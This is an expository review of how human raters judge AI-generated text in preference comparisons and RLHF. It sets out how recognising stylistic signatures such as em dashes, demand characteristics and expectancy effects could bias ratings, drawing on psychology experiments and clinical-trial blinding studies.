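# Rater reactivity when people learn to recognise AI-generated text

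## How people rate AI text, and how recognising it could change their ratings

Rater reactivity is a change in people's judgments of the same material, caused by being studied or by what they infer about the study. Raters score texts or choose between them. Some are paid annotators, and others take part in a study or vote on a public website. Developers of AI language models rely heavily on raters to train models and compare them.

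Raters also see AI text outside work, and some have learned to spot it. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) recounts that people on writing forums and social media have treated frequent em dashes as a sign of AI text since late 2022. A rater who knows this might mark an answer down for sounding like a machine, and the score would then measure something besides the answer's quality.

### How raters give their verdicts

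In the most common set-up, a rater reads a prompt, sees two answers side by side and picks the better one, which is called a preference judgment. In some interfaces, the rater also marks how much better it is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the training method of that name, gives examples of a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Developers have tended to discard this extra detail and keep only which answer the rater preferred.

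A rater can also score one text alone, say from 1 for very poor to 5 for excellent, but two raters who think a text equally good may give it different scores. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) give this reason in *Chatbot Arena* for using pairwise choice on their website, where any visitor can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote.

Chatbot Arena has four voting buttons: the left answer is better, the right answer is better, a tie, or "both are bad". The last judges the answers against a standard rather than against each other. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes this standard as a threshold r, the quality an answer must reach before the voter will accept it. If the better answer falls short of r, the voter rejects both. Otherwise the voter picks whichever seems better.

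### What developers do with the choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such choices into training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the recipe that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote sample answers for GPT-3 to imitate. Next the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs at one go. From those pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward R. Its training minimises

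−log σ(R_preferred − R_rejected)

where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred answer gets a much higher reward. The gap between two rewards stands for the log odds that a contractor would prefer the first answer, that is, the logarithm of the chance for it divided by the chance against. In the last step, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher rewards.

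This calculation doesn't include the contractors' reasons. Choosing an answer because it was more accurate is recorded the same way as choosing it because the other one sounded robotic, so a reward model can learn either preference. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, points out that the whole method assumes preferences reflect stable internal states. Lambert lists how repetitive labelling shifts raters' preferences as an open question.

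### Hidden names, visible style

Researchers hide the source of a text, which is called blinding, because being told the source can change how people rate it. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), the same text gained 13.7 percentage points when it was labelled as human-written rather than AI-written. To avoid this effect, Chatbot Arena shows the models' names only after the vote, and Chiang and colleagues filter out conversations that name a model or its maker. Blinding works as long as raters cannot infer the source some other way, such as from the text's style.

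A stylistic signature is any habit of wording, punctuation, structure or tone that makes a text recognisable as a model's work. The em dash is the best-known example. When Freeburg asked twelve models for short essays, GPT-4.1 produced 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words and Claude Opus 4.6 produced 9.09, while Meta's Llama models produced none. Another signature is the use of headings, bullet points and bold type to answer a casual question.

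Contrast is a subtler habit of AI text. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) found that "rather than" appears about seven times as often in 2026 papers on language technology as in those from 2019. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) found that a similar Mandarin construction, "not X, but Y", appears 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely in the answers of five commercial models as in a human reference.

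None of these signs proves that AI wrote a text. Freeburg's eight human-written essays averaged 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words, but the highest reached 17.12, well above GPT-4.1. Wikipedia's editors, in a guide that FlowingData's *signs of ai writing on wikipedia* (2025) quotes, warn that signs involving punctuation and formatting may not apply outside Wikipedia. The habits are also spreading into papers published under human names. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) reports a 3.3-fold rise in em dashes in the discussion sections of medical preprints. A rater who relies on these signs will sometimes be wrong about the source, and a mistaken belief that AI wrote a text can lower its rating as much as a correct one.

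### A formula for the choice

Several influences on a preference judgment are now in play, and it helps to write them down together. The probability that a rater prefers text A to text B is

P(A over B) = σ(Δq + τΔs − λΔb)

The sign Δ means the value for A minus the value for B.

- q is content quality as the rater perceives it.
- s is the strength of the stylistic signature, for instance how densely the text uses em dashes or bold type.
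- τ (tau) is style taste: how much the rater likes the signature for itself, whoever wrote the text. It is negative if the rater dislikes it.
- b is the source belief, running from 0 (certainly a person) to 1 (certainly an AI).
- λ (lambda) is the source penalty: how far the log odds of choosing a text fall when the rater goes from certainty that a person wrote it to certainty that an AI did.

If two answers, A and B, are equally good and a rater has no preference about style, Δq and τ are both zero. If the rater is 90% sure that an AI wrote A and 30% sure that an AI wrote B, the formula with λ = 1 gives a probability of σ(−0.6), or about 35%, that they pick A. A rater with the same λ who could not recognise the signs of AI text would think both answers equally likely to be AI-written and pick A half the time.

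Chatbot Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method in which the log odds of winning equal the difference between two contestants' strengths. Its "style control" adds terms for differences in length and formatting. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes the aim as finding what people would prefer if every answer had the same style. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the adjusted ranking has been the default view of the leaderboard since May 2025.

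Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, fitted a model of this kind to about 127,000 votes on the French government's arena, Compar:IA. Answers with more bold type won more often, with the odds rising by 11.0% for each standard deviation of difference in bold type, after adjusting for length, other formatting and features of the language.

That 11% cannot be read as τ, and the reason matters for everything else. Suppose each unit of signature raises the rater's source belief by some amount k. Then Δb = kΔs, and the formula becomes

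P(A over B) = σ(Δq + (τ − λk)Δs)

Votes alone show only the combined figure τ − λk. When the result for bold type is positive, raters may still be penalising it as a sign of AI, but liking it enough to outweigh the penalty. Zilinskas and colleagues also caution that their data cannot show that presentation caused the votes, since good answers may simply use more bold. In the simplest case, learning to recognise AI text raises k. Two people with the same tastes and the same opinion of AI can therefore choose differently because only one of them knows that a run of em dashes suggests AI authorship.

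A fair objection is that quality and signature are hard to separate. Of the 307 uses of "not X, but Y" that Peng and colleagues examined, 52.8% were correct but unneeded. A reader who marks those down is arguably responding to padding, which is a fault of content. Anyone using the formula has to decide what counts towards q and what counts towards s, and different studies will decide differently.

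### Four explanations of a low rating

One explanation for a low mark on a text that reads like AI is the source penalty, in which the rater marks the text down because they think an AI wrote it. If so, the mark should recover when the rater stops believing that, even if the text stays the same.

If the cause is instead style taste, the rater is tired of the construction and would dislike it from a human author too, so changing the authorship label would not affect the rating, but removing the construction would. Zamaraeva and colleagues had two experienced researchers judge uses of "rather than" as annoying or legitimate without knowing which papers they came from. The two found about one in ten of the 2026 uses annoying and almost none of the 2019 ones. However, they seldom agreed on which uses were annoying, and the raters behind open preference datasets (people in some, AI judges in others)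 tend to favour the construction. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that a single contrast looks careful in one short answer and grates only when it recurs through a long text. If so, τ could be positive in a chat window and negative in an essay.

Practice may also change raters' taste, in which case learning to recognise a habit would change τ as well as k. The evidence from these annotators is limited and mixed. One labelled 11.5% of the 2026 uses annoying at first and 17.9% in a later session with fresh sentences, and reported growing more sensitive. The other's rate fell from 8.3% to 5.0%.

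A third possibility is that raters' standards rise for all text. People who have seen better answers expect more, so they rate every text lower, whether or not it is recognisable as AI-generated. In the threshold model of Chen and colleagues, this raises the threshold, r. Scores on a rating scale fall and "both are bad" votes become more common, but the formula for choosing between A and B doesn't include r, because r applies equally to both. However, a higher threshold also removes some pairs from the decisive votes, and if those pairs were unusual, the balance among the rest can change. Researchers who use only a rating scale can easily mistake a general rise in standards for a penalty on AI text.

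The last explanation is reverse inference, in which the rater finds the text dull or wrong and concludes that an AI wrote it. Source belief and ratings will then correlate even if λ is zero. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022), which used texts from the 2019 model GPT-2, provides an old example. Annotators compared texts on how interesting they were and on how likely a human was to have written them, and the two resulting rankings correlated at 0.917. The annotators may have found machine text boring, or they may have taken boring text for machine text, and either could produce the same correlation.

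### Human against AI, and AI against AI

How much the source penalty can affect ratings depends on what the rater is comparing. When a person wrote one text and a model wrote the other, a rater who can tell them apart has a large Δb, and λ has its full effect.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), each unit increase in an AI detector's score for an excerpt cut the odds that readers with graduate training in creative writing would choose it for stylistic fidelity by a factor of 6.3. College-educated general readers showed no such penalty. The scores came from software, so they cannot reflect readers labelling excerpts as AI because they disliked them. But the trained readers could have rejected the excerpts either because they suspected AI had written them or because they had learned to dislike cliché, and the result fits both explanations equally well.

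Most RLHF comparisons are between two AI-written texts. Ouyang and colleagues drew most of their pairs from their own fine-tuned models, and Lambert explains that developers still want this kind of data because preference judgments are most useful for training when the answers come from the current family of models. If the rater knows that both texts are AI-written and bears it in mind, b equals 1 for both and Δb is zero, so a source penalty of any size cannot change the choice. The penalty can matter only if the rater has some doubt about where the answers came from and one answer is more recognisable as AI-written than the other.

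Models differ noticeably in how recognisable their text is. Freeburg counted between zero and more than ten em dashes per 1,000 words, depending on the model, and *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) finds that 2026 models use negative contractions such as "don't" about 32 times as often as 2024 models. The differences within one model are probably smaller, but they exist. When Zamaraeva and colleagues had GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, write papers from 2019 abstracts, it used the form "X, not Y" 0.22 times per 1,000 words in first drafts and 0.57 times after revision.

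People's reactions may not fit the formula neatly. Someone who knows that both answers came from a machine may still dislike the one that sounds more like it. The formula counts this reaction as style taste because the rater's belief about the source hasn't changed, even if the rater came to dislike a writing habit by learning what it signals. The distinction hardly matters to a developer, since the same answer loses either way, but it matters a good deal when choosing a remedy, because hiding or changing labels doesn't affect taste.

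### The question and a direct test

The question is whether learning to recognise AI text changes which of two texts a rater prefers when the texts themselves stay the same. If it does, the next question is whether the preference changes because of what the rater believes about who or what wrote each text, or because the rater's taste has changed.

A direct test would recruit raters who cannot yet spot AI text and randomly assign them to a lesson on its stylistic signatures or an equally long lesson on something unrelated. Both groups would then judge the same pairs of texts, some human against AI and some AI against AI. The pairs would include versions in which an editor had strengthened or weakened the signature without changing the content. If only the group taught the signatures disfavoured the recognisable versions, recognition was the cause. To tell λ from τ, the researchers would also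 have to vary raters' beliefs about the source independently, for example by randomising what they tell raters about who wrote each text. A "both are bad" button would help detect a general rise in standards. The lesson would need neutral wording, since raters who guess that the researchers expect them to punish AI text may do so to meet that expectation.

Raters' explanations are poor evidence of why they chose as they did, though asking for explanations would be far easier. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses. In 200 of the trials, Wu secretly swapped in the response they had rejected and asked why they had picked it. Participants didn't notice the swap in 91% of these trials, and some wrote justifications that drew on the text they had rejected.

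Nobody seems to have published a full experiment on whether learning to recognise AI text changes how people rate it. Existing studies each vary one part of the problem, such as the label on a text or what the raters expect, so any answer has to combine their results.

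## Experiments on participants who guess what the researcher wants

Study participants usually try to work out what the study is for, and some adjust their answers to fit. Raters who think the company paying them dislikes AI-sounding text may likewise mark it down, regardless of their own opinion of it. Psychologists have worried about this kind of reactivity for decades, and more recently they have measured it.

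### The good subject

Martin Orne, a hypnosis researcher at Harvard Medical School, wanted to know whether a hypnotist has more control over people than an ordinary experimenter does. To test this, he needed a task that people would refuse to do while awake. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes his failure to find one. His team gave each participant about 2,000 sheets of random digits, took away their watch and asked them to add up every pair of neighbouring numbers, 224 sums to a sheet. The experimenter promised to return eventually. Participants were still working when the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours.

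The team then made the task more pointless. After each sheet, participants picked up a card with their next instruction, which was always to tear the finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start another. They still continued for hours. Afterwards they said it must have been an endurance test or something similar. These were informal trials with three or four people in each group, so they are weak evidence for Orne's point.

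Orne thought that volunteers want the study to succeed, and noticed that they often asked afterwards whether they had ruined it. A "good subject", in his phrase, works out what the researcher hopes to show and helps to show it, largely without being aware of doing so. He defined demand characteristics as "the totality of cues which convey an experimental hypothesis to the subject". They include campus rumours, the recruitment advert and the procedure itself. Anyone who takes the same test before and after some treatment can guess that the researcher expects a change. (Experimenter expectancy, the influence of researchers' own expectations on their results, is a separate problem.)

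Orne and his colleague Karl Scheibe tested the idea in 1964 on sensory deprivation, which means cutting people off from light, sound and other stimulation. Early experiments had seemed to show that this did serious harm. Orne (1966) explains in *Demand Characteristics and the Set to Cooperate* that they kept the surrounding procedures of such an experiment but left out the deprivation. They screened ten people for physical and emotional disorders, had them sign a release form and showed them a red panic button they could use to get out. They asked the participants to report anything strange they saw or smelled, told them there was nothing to worry about, and locked them in a well-lit room with food and water for four hours. They told ten others that they were the control group and kept them in the same conditions for four hours, without the screening, form or button.

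Both groups took tests from earlier deprivation research. The panic-button group showed more of the expected effects on 13 of the 14 quantifiable measures. Only six of the 14 differences passed even a lenient 10% threshold for significance, but the combined result was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

A close replication, *Effects of experimental context, demand characteristics, and situational cues* (Barabasz, Barabasz and O'Neill, 1991), again compared ten people with ten but found no significant difference on any measure. With groups that small, either result could be due to chance. The replicators point to a change in opinion. By 1991, they say, people widely regarded sensory restriction as good for them, and the participants felt positive about it. If that is right, a cue works only if it fits what someone already believes. A rater who already thinks AI prose is bad would need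 little prompting to conclude that a requester, the company or researcher who sets the task, wants less of it.

### Revealing the hypothesis on purpose

Researchers now usually test this by telling some participants, chosen at random, what the researcher expects and seeing whether they behave differently. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* (Coles, Wyatt and Frank, 2025) pooled 252 effects from 52 such studies. On average, being told this moved participants' answers towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations. A standard deviation is the typical spread of answers between people, and psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small effect. But the effects varied widely, and the effect in a new study would probably fall between 0.46 standard deviations against the hypothesis and 0.89 towards it.

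Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) note in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* that most of those studies tested students in person and that the effect was smaller online. The online results are more useful here because people rate AI text on a screen. They don't hear the experimenter's tone of voice, but they can still guess what the researcher wants from the instructions and questions. In *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments*, Iarygina, Hornbæk and Mottelson (2025) warn that researchers in their field give demand characteristics less attention because they think computerised procedures partly protect against them.

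*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) is the most systematic attempt to find the limits of the effect. The researchers pushed participants in opposite directions on 11 standard tasks, using about 19,000 people in all. In one task, the dictator game, each person gets a dollar and decides how much to give to a stranger. The researchers told some participants that they expected people given these instructions to give more, or less, than they normally would (a weak cue). They told others that giving more, or less, would do the researchers a favour (a strong cue). What people would do without any demand should lie between the results of pushing them in each direction.

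With weak cues, those bounds were an average of 0.13 standard deviations apart. According to Woodley and colleagues, weak cues had no statistically significant effect in nine of the 11 games, whereas strong cues consistently changed behaviour, by between 0.23 and 1.06 standard deviations. People who reacted mostly moved in the direction of the cue. De Quidt and colleagues compared the choices of 266 dictator-game players with and without a cue, and report in their online appendix that 180 moved in the direction of the cue and 7 moved against it.

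A World Bank blog post, *more experimenter demand effects*, cautions that the sums at stake in these games were trivial, so participants gave up very little by doing what the researcher wanted. That makes the games a better match for rating, where raters lose nothing by choosing the answer the requester seems to want. Woodley and colleagues, however, cite a study by Winichakul and colleagues in which the same strongly worded direct request had small and inconsistent effects on tasks involving lotteries and charitable donations.

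### Changed beliefs, unchanged answers

Some survey experiments look more like a preference judgment. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known political science studies in surveys of more than 12,000 people. In one, participants chose which of two news items they would prefer to read, each with a headline and an outlet such as Fox News or MSNBC. The researchers told some participants that they expected people to choose outlets friendly to their own party. In a later survey, they told another group that they expected the opposite.

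Neither message reliably changed how much the outlet's politics mattered to people's choices. There was a possible shift against the hypothesis in the first news experiment, but not in the second. Across all the studies, about a third of people guessed the hypothesis without help. In the first survey, telling participants the hypothesis raised the share who could later identify it by only 14 to 19 percentage points, and many participants weren't paying attention.

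Mummolo and Peterson then offered a $0.25 bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. The bonus changed the answers of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In an experiment on whether the United States should attack a country developing nuclear weapons, the effect of describing that country as a democracy grew by 14 percentage points. In another, on welfare, the effect under study grew by 5 points, which was borderline significant. Even the bonus did not change the answers of participants from the survey company Qualtrics, perhaps because they were less attentive. The Mechanical Turk result is the closest of these to a paid rater's position, because the workers' pay depended on giving the answer the researchers wanted.

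Woodley and colleagues checked whether participants in such studies take in the cue. They ran three experiments with 2,252 people on Prolific, another site for paid studies, and asked afterwards what participants thought the hypothesis was. In a dictator game, 57% of those who had read that the researchers expected more giving thought the hypothesis was that people would give a lot, compared with 14% of the control group. But the group that had read this gave 35 cents on average and the control group gave 32, a difference well within what chance could produce.

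The second experiment asked people to imagine being a vet who infects animals for medical research, and to decide whether to quit. A cue that the researchers expected more people to quit raised the share who believed this was the hypothesis from 61% to 85%. The share who quit rose from 55% to 58%, a difference that could again be due to chance. In the third experiment, the researchers flashed a politician's face on screen for 16 milliseconds and told participants that the images would make them feel warmer, or less warm, towards people who shared their politics. This again changed what participants believed the hypothesis was, but not how they felt towards those people.

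Woodley and colleagues pool the three and estimate the effect at 0.04 standard deviations in either direction, with a 99.98% probability that it is smaller than 0.20. This is strong evidence that the effect is small in these tasks, but none of them involved judging text. In their overview *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) also conclude that the potential impact of demand is limited.

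### Pushing back

Some participants do the opposite of what they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call reactance. Woodley and colleagues cite a study by Seetahul and Greitemeyer in which Prolific members who habitually play violent video games downplayed their own aggression when they believed the researchers were trying to prove a link between such games and aggression. Orne had noticed a milder version in people who, unlike these players, had no hobby or other interest to defend. They saw through an obvious cue and tried especially hard to be honest.

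Raters can have a stake in the result too. Someone who uses AI every day and likes it may suspect that a study aims to show prejudice against AI text, and give the answer they recognise as AI-generated a higher mark than they otherwise would. Someone who merely wants to look fair may do the same. Their reactance could conceal a real source penalty. In a mixed group, the effects of people who comply and people who resist could also cancel out, leaving an average effect near zero.

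Woodley and colleagues looked for a mixture of compliers and resisters in their third experiment. Attitude changes did vary more among participants who read that the images would make them feel less warm, as such a mixture would produce. But the researchers found no separate groups when they modelled the data further, so reactance probably doesn't explain their null results.

### Why a paid rater might comply

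If a developer's guidelines tell raters to mark down answers that sound like AI, a rater who does so is following an instruction rather than guessing what the developer wants. In *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings*, McCambridge, de Bruin and Witton (2012) excluded studies of open instructions to change behaviour from their review, because openly stating the researchers' preference amounts to an intervention. By the same reasoning, a fall in scores for AI-sounding answers after the guideline appeared would mainly show that raters had read the guideline.

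Because "AI-sounding" is vague, raters still have to decide whether it covers em dashes, bullet points or a cheerful closing line, and they will probably try to guess what the requester has in mind. They may even infer a rule about AI-sounding text from guidelines that don't contain one, for instance if every example of a bad answer happens to be full of bold type. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies such a rule in real annotation guidelines.

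Approval scores give raters a reason to guess carefully what the researcher wants. On Prolific and Mechanical Turk, requesters can reject work, and the worker then loses pay and reputation. Woodley and colleagues report that Prolific removes most people whose approval rate is below 97%. Someone with 500 completed tasks falls to 97% after 15 rejections. A nervous rater might therefore mark down the AI-sounding answer to be safe.

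All of Woodley and colleagues' participants had approval rates above 99% to protect, and the cues still didn't change their behaviour. But a dictator game has no wrong answer, and participants had little reason to think that a researcher would reject their work because they kept 68 cents. A rater has more reason to fear rejection if the requester believes that one of the two answers is better.

Agreement checks can reward raters for guessing the expected answer. Many requesters could compare a rater's choices with those of colleagues, or with an answer key, and drop raters who disagree too often. Suppose a rater finds two answers equally good but expects 70% of colleagues to reject the one that sounds like AI. If they chose at random, they would match a given colleague half the time. If they always rejected the AI-sounding answer, they would expect to match 70% of the time, even though they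 don't dislike AI text. If every rater reasoned this way, they would all reject that answer, and the high agreement would look like proof of a shared taste.

The last cue is the questions themselves. When a form puts "Which answer is better?" beside "Which was written by AI?", raters may infer that the two should be connected, much as people who take a test twice may infer that something should have changed. Some raters will make their answers consistent, and others will overcorrect to show that they are fair. A requester who needs both answers can collect every quality judgment before mentioning authorship. Woodley and colleagues likewise asked about the hypothesis only after participants had made their decisions.

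### Obedience and the rater's own penalty

In the formula for choosing between A and B, obedience adds one more term. Write η (eta) for how far the log odds of choosing an answer fall, per unit of stylistic signature, because the rater thinks the requester wants less of it. The number multiplying Δs, which was τ − λk, becomes

τ − λk − η

A rater may like bold type and not care who wrote the answer, but still vote against answers that use bold type because they think the requester hates it. Their votes can therefore be identical to those of a rater who distrusts machines.

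A rater who marks down recognisable AI text to please the project's owner should stop doing so on a project whose owner doesn't mind it, even while still knowing that an AI wrote the text. A rater who marks text down because an AI wrote it would keep doing so on the new project. The first rater's votes are what a developer wants after asking for less AI-sounding answers, but they would be misleading if presented as a measure of what readers like.

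A requester could estimate η with the method of de Quidt and colleagues, by telling some raters that it expects them to prefer the plainer answer, telling others the opposite, and measuring the difference between the two groups' choices. Orne suggested a simpler check, in which people see the whole procedure without taking part and then say what they think the researcher wants. If outsiders who have only read the guidelines predict that the requester wants em dashes marked down, real raters could have worked it out too, which would make demand a plausible explanation. Orne called the technique an approximation and not a proof.

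### How large the shift could be

The table converts these effects into votes between two answers that raters would otherwise choose equally often. It uses a conversion that Woodley and colleagues apply to their own results, in which one standard deviation corresponds to a change of π/√3, or about 1.81, in log odds.

| Cue | Shift in standard deviations | Share still choosing the AI-sounding answer |
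|---|---|---|
| Weak cue, average of 11 tasks (de Quidt and colleagues) | 0.13 | 44% |
| Likely upper limit, three online experiments (Woodley and colleagues) | 0.20 | 41% |
| Average of 52 studies (Coles and colleagues) | 0.21 | 41% |
| Strong cue, least responsive task (de Quidt and colleagues) | 0.23 | 40% |
| Strong cue, most responsive task (de Quidt and colleagues) | 1.06 | 13% |

These figures are rough, and those from de Quidt and colleagues are probably high for this purpose, because they compare people pushed in opposite directions and the table treats the whole gap as a push in one direction. When raters only pick up a hint, demand alone could plausibly take away up to about nine votes in a hundred from the AI-sounding answer, and quite possibly none. A much larger penalty in a study with only subtle cues would need some other cause. This includes studies that label the same text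 as human or AI, where the label itself gives participants a clue to the hypothesis.

An explicit rule backed by pay or approval is closer to a strong cue, so the loss could be several times larger. A shift of 0.20 lowers an answer's share of the votes from 50% to 41%, but the same shift lowers a 90% share only to 86%. Demand effects would therefore do the most damage when a developer is comparing two answers of nearly equal quality.

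### From a single session to months of annotation

Nearly all of these participants saw one cue, made one or a few decisions and left. They never learned whether they had guessed the researcher's wishes correctly. An annotator who works for the same requester for months learns from rejected work and agreement scores which choices the requester favours. Annotators also have a continuing income to protect, and a requester may test them on the guidelines, so fewer of them will miss the cue than in Mummolo and Peterson's surveys. These differences could make demand effects stronger than in the experiments. Even a weak effect would persist in a larger dataset, because collecting more judgments averages out random mistakes but not a bias that raters share.

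The urge to please could also fade over time, as people get used to the job and stop wondering what anyone wants. McCambridge and colleagues describe a 1970 study of 73 furniture workers whose productivity rose only briefly after researchers revealed that they were studying them, although the reviewers consider its evidence weak. In a trial on healthy eating with follow-ups at three and six months, the amount of fruit and veg students reported eating did not differ between the 58 who had worked out the aims and the 367 who had not. The reviewers found only seven studies of demand characteristics outside the laboratory, one of which was an experiment. None of the seven involved rating text, so it is still unknown whether an annotator's urge to please grows or fades over months on the job.

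## Assessors who know or guess what they are judging

Even raters who are not trying to please the requester have expectations, and someone who expects AI text to be bland may find it bland. Psychologists call this experimenter expectancy because they first studied it in people who run experiments.

### The "maze-bright" rats

In 1963 the psychologists Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode published a rat experiment whose real subjects were the students training the rats. Rosenthal and Jacobson (1968) describe the set-up in *Teacher Expectations for the Disadvantaged*. Twelve psychology students each received five rats of the same strain and had to teach them to run a maze. Six students were told that their rats had been bred for brightness in mazes, and the other six that theirs would probably do badly for genetic reasons.

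The "bright" rats did better from the start, and some "dull" ones sometimes wouldn't leave the starting position. New Hampshire Public Radio (2018) reports a difference of almost two to one. That ratio is rough, with six students on each side, but a follow-up in which rats learned to press a lever gave a similar result. *Stop Fooling Yourself!* (2024) reports that every group of students who believed their rats were bright got better performance from them than the groups with "dull" rats did.

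The belief could have affected the results through handling, observation or recording. Rosenthal favoured handling as the explanation. In a questionnaire afterwards, students with "bright" rats reported being friendlier to them and touching them more often and more gently, and Rosenthal told New Hampshire Public Radio that gentle handling can improve a rat's performance. But a hopeful student might also have counted a hesitant turn as correct, or written down the wrong time. *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*, a paper on research into animal behaviour, cites psychological studies in which two-thirds of recording errors favoured the observer's hypothesis. The students themselves reported the learning times, so all three could have contributed.

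A finished text stays the same whatever the rater thinks of it, so expectancy cannot act through handling, which Rosenthal thought was the most important route. It can affect only how the rater observes the text and records the rating. (Live chat is a partial exception, since a suspicious user may ask harder follow-up questions.) The rat experiment therefore probably overstates the effect of expectancy on text ratings.

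Rosenthal and Fode also ran an experiment with human participants, who rated how successful or unsuccessful people in photographs looked. Participants gave mostly ratings of success when the student running the session expected success, and mostly ratings of failure when the student expected failure. In *The Experimenter's Expectancy Effect*, Chow (1994) had three groups repeat the experiment and found no effect of expectancy.

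In the most famous of these studies, Rosenthal and Jacobson told teachers that certain pupils, about a fifth of the total and in fact chosen at random, were about to make unusual intellectual gains. Hock reports in *What You Expect Is What You Get* that the named children gained 12.2 IQ points over the year and the others 8.2, with the difference coming from the first two grades. Critics such as Richard Snow of Stanford University have disputed the finding for decades, mainly because they consider the IQ test unreliable for children that young.

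### Blinded and non-blinded assessors in the same trial

The outcome assessor in a clinical trial, who examines patients and scores their condition, is a closer parallel to a text rater. If assessors know which patients had the real treatment, their hope that it works may affect the scores.

Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues looked for trials in which both blinded and non-blinded assessors judged the same outcome. Comparing their judgements within a trial keeps the treatment and the patients the same, much as showing one text under two labels keeps the words the same. They published three reviews between 2012 and 2014, one for each type of outcome. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016) gives their estimates.

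| Outcome | Measure of the bias | Estimate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, such as whether a wound has healed | Ratio of odds ratios | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) |
| Score on a scale | Difference in standard deviations | −0.23 (−0.40 to −0.06) |
| Time until an event | Ratio of hazard ratios | 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93) |

The estimate in each row means that non-blinded assessors found a larger benefit than blinded ones. Suppose blinded assessors find that a treatment multiplies the odds of a bad outcome by 0.80. A ratio of 0.64 means that non-blinded assessors would typically report 0.80 × 0.64, or about 0.51. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* puts the exaggeration at between 27% and 68%, depending on the type of outcome. The higher figure is for scores on a scale, and is large partly because the effects that blinded assessors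 found were modest.

The first two estimates agree well when converted into votes. A bias of either size against an answer would cut its share of the votes from 50% to about 40%.

*Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* notes that in one of the Hróbjartsson studies the non-blinded assessors over-rated treated patients but did not under-rate the others. Raters of text might likewise over-rate writing they believe is human without under-rating writing they believe is AI-generated. Preference judgments cannot distinguish a bias for human writing from a bias against AI writing, because λ, the source penalty in the formula for choosing between texts, represents only the difference in how raters treat the two sources.

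### Reviews that found little or no bias

Other reviews compare trials that blinded their assessors with different trials that didn't, and their results are much less striking. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* pooled four sets of such comparisons and found no average effect, with a ratio of odds ratios of 1.01 (confidence interval 0.90 to 1.13). That figure combines subjective outcomes with objective ones such as death, where an assessor has little opportunity to err.

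*Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* (2024) reported a ratio of 1.00 across 858 trials and 1.01 (0.92 to 1.11) for subjective outcomes alone. These outcomes were harms, though, and an assessor who hopes a drug works may have no strong expectation about whether it causes headaches.

In *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023), pooled comparisons between trials suggest, with low certainty, that non-blinded assessors may exaggerate benefits. Comparisons within trials suggest, with moderate certainty, that they probably do.

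The within-trial comparisons deserve more weight for a question about unchanged texts. Trials that differ in blinding also differ in size, funding and care, and any of these could hide a bias or create the appearance of one. But few trials use both blinded and unblinded assessors, and researchers may include both because they already suspect bias. The 40% figure is therefore better read as what can happen with a subjective outcome and a hopeful assessor than as an average for all assessors.

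Even deceiving raters directly does not always change their scores. *Repeatability of flatfish reflex impairment assessments based on video recordings* showed raters duplicate video clips of fish reflexes, one labelled with the true time the fish had spent out of water and the other with a time 15 or 30 minutes too long. Raters who expected air to weaken the reflexes were no more likely to give the falsely labelled copy a lower score.

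The difference may arise because a fish's reflex is easier to define than a good answer. According to *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*, observers are more prone to bias when the thing they measure is poorly defined or hard to perceive, when the judgment is subjective, and when they have an interest in the result. Judging which answer is better is subjective, and "better" is usually poorly defined.

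Some raters are also more like a trial's patients than its assessors. A rater asked which story they enjoyed more is reporting their own experience, and their belief about who wrote each story may change that experience. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* gives an exaggeration of 0.56 standard deviations when patients who know their treatment report their own outcomes, more than twice the figure for assessors using a scale. By the same conversion, an effect of that size would lower a 50% share of votes to 27%. Beliefs about authorship should affect a rater checking code against a specification less than one choosing between poems.

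### Treatments that reveal themselves

Blinding can fail even when nobody discloses who received which treatment. In functional unblinding, people infer the treatment from its effects, such as a dry mouth or, with psychedelic drugs, hallucinations. *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns* cites a 2026 review of 112 randomised psychedelic trials, fewer than a third of which checked whether blinding had worked. Both participants and investigators often guessed the treatment correctly.

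*Short-Term and Late-Term Effects of Psilocybin on Symptoms in Major Depression* (2026) did check whether patients could guess their treatment. The trial compared psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, with niacin, a vitamin that makes the skin flush, so that the comparison group would also feel something. Of the 33 patients who answered, 32 guessed correctly.

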